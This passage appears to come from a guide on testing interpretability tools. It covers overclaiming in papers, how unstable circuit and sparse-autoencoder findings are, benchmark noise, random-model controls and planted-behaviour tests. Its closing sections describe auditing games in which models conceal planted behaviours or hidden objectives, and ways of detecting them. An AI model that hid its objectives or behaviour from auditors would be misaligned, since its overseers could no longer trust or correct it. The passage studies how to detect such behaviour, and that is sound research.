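Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their methods can establish. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and gave each claim two rungs, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording implied. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording was on a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these claims were one rung too high, typically because a paper described the result of an intervention as "the circuit". In 12.4% of claims the gap was two rungs, for example when a paper went from a probe's accuracy to what the model "encodes". Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of overclaiming,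 at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%. Overclaiming was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the text.

The coders were language models, and they often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims again from identical instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 on the rung of the method but only 0.56 on the rung of the claim, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of claims and Mistral Large in 66%. Opus 4.5 found one in 42% on its second attempt.

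Words like "encodes" have no settled meaning, which is part of the difficulty. The paper's coding instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an association. The instructions also made no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". When the team reclassified claims whose gap depended only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47.0%. "Around half" is a fair summary if the reader remembers the wide margin. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence that the findings are wrong, since a paper can describe a sound experiment in inflated language.

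Buyers can check a sales document the same way, by looking at its verbs. Claims that use "predicts" or "is active on" need only evidence of an association, while claims that use "drives", "controls" or "is responsible for" need evidence from an intervention at least. Goodfire says on its product page that Silico shows what predictions are "driven by", which is a claim of the second kind.

### The claim about real biology

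"Real understanding of biology" combines a claim about the model, that its prediction depends on a certain feature, with a claim about the world, that this feature reflects the disease and not an accident of data collection.

The best published support comes from Pleiades, Prima Mente's Alzheimer's model. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the company found that fragment length dominates the model's decisions, then built a simple classifier based on that finding. The classifier worked on an independent group of patients and outperformed earlier kinds of biomarker. This partly fills the gap in the medical literature, because it suggests that length carries information about the disease. It doesn't show that Pleiades relies on length, because the classifier is a separate model and could succeed on new patients even if Pleiades used something else.

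To test the claim about Pleiades, a researcher could select fragments so that patients and healthy people had the same range of lengths, then run the model again. Accuracy should drop sharply if the model relies mainly on length; if it hardly changes, the claim is false. Testing the claim about the disease requires blood from clinics that handle samples differently. Suppose the original clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage altered the fragments. Length would then predict the diagnosis there and at any clinic that did the same, but not elsewhere.

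Goodfire also points to Evo 2, a genomics model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Goodfire says that splitting the model into features reveals where predictions reflect "real biology versus artifacts". Some of those features match known landmarks in DNA, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. These matches are associations. Experiments that steer the features would be interventions, but Goodfire described its own as preliminary when Arc announced Evo 2.

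Both examples are successes that Goodfire chose to publish, but on its product page Goodfire makes the promise for models in general. A buyer therefore also needs to know how often Silico reports biology when a model has learned an artifact. If engineers deliberately trained a model on an artifact and Silico reported biology, that one mistake would refute the promise as it stands. It would not refute a claim that Silico is right 95% of the time, which is a good reason for Goodfire to make that kind of claim instead.

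A statement that fits the evidence on Pleiades would be much narrower. It would say that Silico identifies the property of DNA fragments that most affects the predictions of one version of Pleiades, on blood samples like those in the study. The user would be a researcher choosing which biomarker to investigate next. A false lead would waste some months of laboratory work, and a missed lead would leave a useful biomarker unexplored. Goodfire's own article on the Alzheimer's work describes the benefit as faster "hypothesis generation". A hospital that wanted to use Pleiades to diagnose patients would need a separate statement with far more serious consequences for errors, because mistaking an artifact for biology could lead doctors to tell healthy people that they have Alzheimer's.

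## Checking that the tool gives the same answer twice

Once a buyer has written the claim down, the easiest way to test it is to run the tool again. If the tool attributes the same behavior to different parts of the model on two runs, at least one report is wrong or incomplete. The buyer can learn this without knowing the right answer.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same analyst uses the same settings. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when a different analyst makes different but defensible choices. The FDA researchers' consistency criterion differs from both because it changes the input. Medical laboratories use the same two terms. CLSI's *User Verification of Precision Implementation Guide*, from the US-based body that writes laboratory standards, defines repeatability as holding essentially everything the same and reproducibility as varying everything. JCGM,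 the international committee that defines measurement terms, adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not. A buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim that its results are reproducible unless the supplier also lists those conditions.

### How a laboratory tests each

Chesher (2008), in *Evaluating Assay Precision*, says the developer of a blood test should check its repeatability by measuring samples at two or more concentrations, each twice per run, with two runs a day for 20 days. Chesher warns that measuring one sample 20 times in a row makes a test look more precise than it is, because conditions during that one run may not be typical.

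A laboratory that buys the test does a shorter check. In Chesher's example, it measures the calcium in one sample three times a day for five days and gets results between 1.950 and 2.025 mmol/L. The standard deviation is 0.023 within a day. With day-to-day variation included, it is about 0.026, which is higher than the 0.024 the manufacturer claimed. The laboratory still accepts the claim because 15 results are too few to distinguish the two values. CLSI's *User Verification of Precision and Estimation of Bias* (2014) says that such a check has "relatively weak power to reject precision claims".

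Testing reproducibility requires several laboratories, each with its own staff and equipment. ISO (1994), the international standards body, notes that results usually vary more when the operators or equipment differ than when one operator repeats the test.

A standard deviation can measure how much a probe's scores vary between runs, but it doesn't work for circuits or pages of text. Researchers compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 50 of them shared, have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%. For written conclusions, the buyer can count how often two runs lead to different statements.

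Repeatability is easy for some tools, because software that fixes its random seed (the number that determines its random choices) should return the same circuit every time. Reproducibility is harder, both in AI and in other fields. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes a project by Aczel and colleagues in which at least five analysts reanalysed the original data for each of 100 published social science findings. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an opposite effect.

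### One behaviour, 7,561 circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a similar test of circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The software estimates how much each of the model's 32,491 connections matters to the answer, then keeps the most important ones as the circuit.

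An analyst has to make seven choices, and Mahale took every option from a published implementation. Combining them gave 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices. One of the options crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the performance threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim. Mahale had registered the plan and the criteria for success before the main run.

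Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The code classified the behaviour as mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible statements.

Pairs of specifications led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of specifications. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and accounted for 28.5%. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

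Mahale calls the share of pairs that differ the flip rate:

F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of specifications and nᵢ is the number that produced statement i. The modal share is the largest nᵢ divided by N.

Suppose ten analysts examine the pharmacy's model to find where the warfarin warning comes from. Five say early layers, three say late layers and two say middle layers. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. The modal share, which is the share of analysts who gave the most common answer, is 0.5. A pharmacy that hired only one of the ten would get a confident answer without learning that the analysts disagree.

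Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement as evidence only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 20%, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. The GPT-2 statements had a modal share of 41.1%, far below the required 80%.

The rule's advantage is that nobody needs to decide which analyst is right, but for the same reason it can't catch a mistake that all of them make. It also rewards vagueness, since more analysts will agree on a vaguer statement. Mahale's vaguest version had only two possible statements, and its modal share rose to 72.9%, which still fails. The rule also counts every combination of settings equally. Real analysts often keep the software's default settings, so two of them would probably agree more often than Mahale's figures suggest. But if both used the defaults, the second result adds little to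 the first.

### What standardising the choices achieves

A regulator or buyer could reduce disagreement by requiring every analyst to make the same choice. Mahale calculated how much each requirement would help, starting from a flip rate of 73.2%.

| Choice to standardise | What the analyst decides | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's performance | 59.4% |
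| Ablation operator | What to substitute for a connection's normal signal when switching it off | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | What to measure when ranking the connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must perform to be accepted | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the prompts that supply the substitute signals | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 72.3% |
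| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

Circuit size matters more than any of these. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from analysts ending up with circuits of different sizes. When Mahale also removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, which is above the 20% limit set in advance.

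Even the 27.5% figure understates the problem. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, but so did random circuits of those sizes, because a circuit that large involves nearly every part of the model. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size.

Random circuits are a useful comparison because they contain no information about how the model does the task. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the real ones had a lower flip rate than the random ones, 27.5% against 42.3%. An earlier comparison had shown the opposite, with 73.2% for the real circuits against 67.7% for random sets with the same mix of sizes. This was another effect of the largest circuits, which can produce only one statement when drawn at random. Circuit discovery therefore finds something about the model, but not enough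 to support the statements.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so at the time of writing. The surviving specifications are also unevenly spread across the four evaluation metrics, with 52% coming from one metric.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found similar instability in a study that included somewhat larger models. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original examples and searching for the circuit again each time. The circuits overlapped by 56% on average, and the Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%. In Mahale's study, about 1% of pairs reached that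 level.

### Could different circuits describe the same computation?

The disagreement between circuits matters much less if the model has several sets of connections that do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of such redundancy in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must produce D.

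In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections turned up in all three repeat extractions, but each circuit did about as well on test questions from the other runs as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that the model has spare routes, and small differences in the data determine which ones the software keeps. They also trained six small models to use different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests could have found large separate mechanisms in the Pythia models if there had been any.

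Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the GPT-2 circuits got the same examples right. Any two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.015. The circuits succeeded about equally often, but often on different examples, so they were not interchangeable.

The two results are compatible because the circuits differed greatly in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a slow method that tests the effect of removing each connection. In all but the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes. Mahale also used faster methods that estimate each connection's importance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one such method, EAP-IG, at the same circuit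 sizes, the resulting circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy in all but the smallest model.

The objection is therefore convincing for accurate circuits from a careful method, but not for a report that names a location. An engineer who reads that the warning comes from early layers may edit those layers, and the model may keep warning customers through another route. A supplier can avoid this by reporting only what most runs have in common. In the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, the connections that appeared in at least three of five test conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same idea to analysts' settings, sorting connections into a core, a contingent group and noise. However, its experiments covered only short factual prompts on models with one to two billion parameters.

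Sometimes the model really does use a different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. The pharmacy's model might also handle "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "I'm on warfarin and my back hurts, is ibuprofen OK?" differently. If so, the tool should give different answers for the two, so the report has to specify which wordings it covers.

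Developers can also design a method to be stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests image classifiers with a method that leaves out any component whose role is uncertain, and reports an average overlap of 97% across 40 random seeds. That is impressive, but it covers only changes of seed, which made almost no difference in Mahale's study. A buyer would still need to know whether the results stay the same when the analyst changes the settings.

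### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose training starts from random weights, have a similar problem. To test how much the starting weights matter, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in the other and counted the two as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

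On Pythia 160M, a small model, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Comparing more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features found in more than one. With nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

A feature with a convincing label may not reappear when the SAE is retrained. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature would be active. The closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. If the pharmacy's supplier retrained its SAE, the "drug interactions" feature might disappear even though the pharmacy's model had not changed. A report that the model has no feature for some dangerous behaviour is even less reliable,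 because an SAE trained with another seed might have one.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, with most features appearing in either nearly every SAE or almost none. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different, the SAEs had only about 16,000 features and the matching rule was looser.

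The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions, which suffered little even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Their labels more often described surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the model's activations each time, but each SAE divided it differently. A supplier could print the reappearance rate beside every feature label, and a buyer should be wary of any conclusion that depends on a feature with a low rate.

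### Whether the benchmarks are stable

A supplier may answer these doubts with a benchmark score showing that its SAE is better than others. The standard set of tests is SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of its measures, and Chanin also co-authored SAEBench.

The audit began by scoring the same SAE five times with different seeds, so that any change in the score was noise. The most reliable measure, sae-probes, tests whether a few features are enough to classify text. One version averaged 0.800, and a difference of more than 0.008 between two SAEs would probably be real. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the features for one category, such as a profession, leaves other categories alone. One version of TPP averaged 0.094, and only a difference of more than 0.083 would be reliable, so a supplier's score could rise from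 0.09 to 0.15 without any real improvement.

Chanin then tracked the scores while SAEs trained. In some versions, scores on TPP and a measure called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) got worse with more training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also built artificial data with known features. On this data, SCR at its usual setting ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit recommends dropping both measures.

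Small improvements were hard to detect even with better measures. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, using three seeds for each. On several measures, including one version of sae-probes, each seed produced a different winner. A supplier that ran the comparison once could in good faith announce a winner that would have lost with another seed. Most of the audit used one language model, Gemma-2-2b, though the noise was similar on SAEs from other model families. A good result on sae-probes is useful evidence if the supplier also reports the spread across training seeds.

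### A test the buyer can run

The pharmacy can use the laboratory's short check for repeatability and Mahale's two formulas for reproducibility. It should choose its tolerance before seeing any results.

1. **List the possible answers.** For the warfarin question, these might be "the model combines the two drugs", "the model reacts to any prescription drug" and "something else". If the tool writes reports, two members of staff sort them into these groups without knowing which run each came from.
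2. **Repeat with nothing changed.** Keep the model, tool version, questions and settings the same, and run the tool five times a day for five days. For a probe, count the questions whose scores cross the cut-off from one run to the next. An AI agent costs more to repeat: 25 diagnoses would use up three to five weeks of the experiments included in a Silico subscription, so the pharmacy may have to settle for ten.
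3. **Repeat with defensible changes.** Ask the supplier for every setting that a competent analyst could justify, with a published source for each. Pick combinations at random, so that the supplier can't choose the ones that agree. Draw new questions and reword some of them. Fix the size of any circuit in advance, and retrain any SAE with a new seed.
4. **Calculate the flip rate and modal share.** Report the runs that gave no answer separately. More than half of Mahale's specifications fell into this group, and a supplier that left them out would make its tool look more dependable than it is.
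5. **Check that the answer can change.** Ask the tool about an unrelated behaviour, such as how the model answers questions about opening hours. If the tool still points to the same layers, its agreement about warfarin means little.

Ten runs are enough to expose an inconsistent tool but too few to show that a tool is consistent. If eight of ten randomly chosen runs agree, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of runs that would agree is 44% to 97%. Even if all ten agree, the true share could be as low as 69%. To be confident that at least 80% of runs would agree, the pharmacy would need about 46 matching answers out of 50. Fifty runs are practical for a probe or a small circuit, but probably not for an agent that spends hours on each diagnosis.

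If the tool fails, the supplier can still narrow its claim. For example, if nearly every run supports the finding that the model reacts to any prescription drug, the supplier could report only that and leave out the layers. The pharmacy should then test the narrower claim on new questions, because the supplier chose it after seeing which answers agreed.

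## Testing the tool on models where the right answer is known

A tool that gives consistent answers can still be wrong, so the buyer needs to test it on a model whose contents are already known. A negative control contains nothing to find, so anything the tool reports is false. A positive control contains something an engineer deliberately put there, which the tool should find. Medical laboratories do much the same when they run a blank sample and a sample of known concentration alongside patients' blood.

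### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested each of the scan's thousands of points separately, and it found some in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty comes out positive by chance, so testing 10,000 points would produce about 500 false positives. Correcting for the number of tests removes nearly all of them.

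*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the salmon experiment as a warning to AI researchers. The paper tested BERT, a language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The paper deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, as the salmon experiment did, and applying one would probably remove the correlations.

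The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a model with random weights still preserves information about the words in a review. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference. In the same way, the pharmacy's probe could learn to detect "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" in a model that has learned nothing about medicine. Because a probe can beat chance this way, a finding has to beat an explicit alternative, such as what the same tool finds in a copy of the model with random weights.

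The paper turns this into a test. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on B random versions of the model and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The pharmacy's probe classified 94.5% of the 1,000 questions correctly. If two of 20 random versions did at least as well, p would be 3/21, or 0.14, and the pharmacy would have no good evidence that its model has learned anything about dangerous combinations. The probe could still flag risky questions for a pharmacist, but a simple word filter might do that too. Twenty random versions are enough to get p below 0.05, since the smallest possible p is 1/21.

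The team tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random versions each time.

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. The trained model's lead grew in later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers do contain this information, but much of it was already there in the words themselves.
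- **Geography.** The probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. Before the first layer, they already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the names through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead, so it had learned some geography during training.

The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights shows what a tool can find from the model's design and input alone. For the geography test, the team kept the trained representation of each word and randomised only the layers, which isolated what the trained layers add. Shuffling the labels shows whether the tool would find a pattern even where none exists. To test a claim about a particular neuron, an analyst can rotate the activations, which preserves the information but spreads it over different neurons. Several of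 these controls take no more computation than running the model once.

### Heatmaps of models that know nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the randomisation test that the FDA researchers later used to check fidelity. They randomised a model's weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, and one layer at a time, and compared each new heatmap with the original. A heatmap that stays the same can't help anyone debug the model. A second test compared heatmaps from a normally trained model with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

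Some popular methods failed because their heatmaps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples. A doctor could have looked at a sensible-looking heatmap of an X-ray from one of these methods without learning anything about the model.

A method can also fail a control because of the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes new tasks in which each image contained more than one object but only one determined the label. For instance, one model learned to name a shape and another to name a digit in the same picture. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, because its heatmaps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from the ones it produced for a random model. If an image contains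 only one object, a method that highlights objects will probably pick it out whatever the model has learned. The pharmacy should therefore test heatmaps on questions that mention three drugs, only two of which interact.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

SAEs also find plausible features in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They scored each feature's machine-written label by how well it predicted where the feature was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models.

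Features from random models usually responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word aspirin" can perfectly predict when a feature activates but provide no information about what the model has learned about aspirin. The label score doesn't detect this difference, but a simple count of the different tokens that activate each feature would. Heap and colleagues used a more refined version of that count.

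Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction, meaning the pattern of activations that it stands for. They built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
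- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
- Frozen encoder: random numbers largely determine when each feature is active. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

If the standard metrics show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines, but the scores were close. On interpretability, another score for labels, the baselines reached 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature can classify text, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing an SAE's features can, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French, the baselines scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

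These headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The table covers one SAE design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of the SAE | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

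The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on causal editing, is much less random than its name suggests and could learn a great deal. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. After that turn, the direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas a random direction in a model of this size typically has about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score fell to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64.

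The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner comparison, and it scored 0.55 on causal editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored close to 0.5 on this metric, so it showed little difference between them. In 30 comparisons with frozen versions, the trained SAEs were significantly better on reconstruction in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the baselines "match" trained SAEs.

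The result is still a serious problem for a supplier that advertises a score of 0.72 on sparse probing, because an SAE with random directions can get most of that score. The metric picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and among that many, some will fit by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. A buyer should ask how much higher the supplier's SAE scores than the three baselines on each metric. For the models in the study, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so three baselines would cost about $86 at $2.40 an hour, the price in Goodfire's cost comparison.

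They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs had a respectable reconstruction score of about 0.71, but one recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Real models are messier than this artificial data, but the result should worry the pharmacy because dangerous drug combinations are rare in its customers' questions. An SAE could reconstruct the model's activations well and still have no feature for those combinations.

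### Metrics that passed the test

Some metrics do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses image models and photographs that people had already labelled, including photographs of birds labelled for details such as breast pattern. Its first metric selects up to three features for each label and measures how well their combined activity matches the label.

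The second metric uses pairs of images that differ in one respect. Editing software gives a bird with a plain breast a spotted one, or removes an umbrella from a street scene. The score is

change in the features for what was added − change in the features for what was removed

If the feature labels are correct, the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. When Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one, both metrics fell sharply, the second almost to zero.

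Three older metrics did worse. One, which measures whether each feature responds to similar images, barely changed. Another, which measures whether the SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The third worked on images of everyday scenes but not on images of birds.

The two SAE studies are compatible. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs only with an entirely random one, which is much easier to beat than an SAE with one trained half. Their metrics have not been tested against half-random SAEs. The paired images are still the better test for a buyer, because matching alone can mislead. In one SAE design, larger versions matched the bird labels better but responded less reliably to the edits.

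Paired questions are easier to make than paired photographs. The pharmacy could replace "ibuprofen" with "a knee bandage" in a few hundred questions and check that the "drug interactions" feature switches off. It could also change only the customer's name and check that the feature stays on.

### Planting the answer

Negative controls catch false findings, but a tool that never reported anything would pass them all. To test whether a tool can find something real, an engineer has to build a known behavior into a model. For the pharmacy, the engineer would make two copies of the model and fine-tune them (train them further on a few thousand examples each). The engineer would train one copy until it warns everyone who mentions a prescription drug, and the other until it warns only about dangerous pairs. Someone who doesn't know which copy is which would then run the tool on both. The tool fails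 if it reports that both copies combine the two drug names.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested interpretability tools on 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B whose decision rules were known. Each copy learned to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from a description with ten fields like price and colour. The rule for each decision was a decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. The researchers kept only copies that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong fields, and a third learned no explanation.

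A language model, GPT-5.1, then received ten of a copy's decisions, with or without readings from one interpretability tool, and proposed a rule to explain them. A second model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the percentage of those cases in which the second model correctly predicted the copy's decision. Random guessing would score around 50%.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
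|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method that scores how much each field contributes to the decision, was the best tool and helped in all three groups, by four to six percentage points. SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for one worked better than any tool. Zhong and colleagues controlled the explanations because an auditor who skipped that comparison could credit a tool with finding something that asking the model would also have revealed.

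In one analysis of why SAE features did so poorly, the gradient methods' scores separated the fields that mattered to the decision from those that did not, while the SAE scores did no better than chance. The features reflected what was in the description, such as the car's colour, whether or not the model used it. This is again the difference between association and cause, but here the right answer is known. The experiment used one small model and simple rules, and GPT-5.1 could not choose which cases to see. A supplier with a better way of presenting SAE features might do better, and could use this benchmark to show it.

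In an auditing game, a model hides a planted behaviour and an auditor has to discover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual scoring, which compares auditors who have the tool with auditors who don't. In 2025, Marks and colleagues published an auditing game in which the model had a hidden objective, and Bricken and colleagues built AI agents that uncovered a model's hidden goal. One success shows that discovery is possible, but a buyer also needs to know how often the same auditor fails and how well it does without the tool.

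### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces that ordinary training may not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to treat false facts as true, give risky financial advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens.

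The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the team added the difference back into a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke, the model wrote about cake recipes. An AI agent that had these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no readings.

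Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model does slightly better if it always carries a signal for cake. When they removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

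A supplier could therefore find every planted rule in the pharmacy's copies and still miss a fault that the original model picked up from millions of varied documents. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, behaviour was easier to audit when it was planted through synthetic documents than through demonstrations. For these reasons, a failure on a planted behaviour is stronger evidence than a success. A tool that can't find a rule that an engineer deliberately trained into a small model is unlikely to find a subtler one in a large model.

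### The weakest signal a tool can detect

After showing that its test detects a high dose, a laboratory dilutes the sample until the test fails and reports the lowest concentration that the test still detects reliably. An engineer can test an interpretability tool in the same way, diluting a planted behaviour by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues tested their method on models trained on 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to the training data substantially weakened the traces. When they added 40,000, none of their agents averaged above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming only the subject. The method therefore reaches its limit on these models at some point before the unrelated documents equal the false ones in number.

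Dilution can also weaken the behaviour itself. One of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, absorbed the false facts less well as the unrelated text increased. A tool that finds nothing in such a model may be right, so the engineer has to confirm that the behaviour is still there before counting a miss. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports this check on 13 AuditBench models, using criteria set in advance. The planted behaviour had to appear on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an ordinary model. Seven of the 13 models passed.

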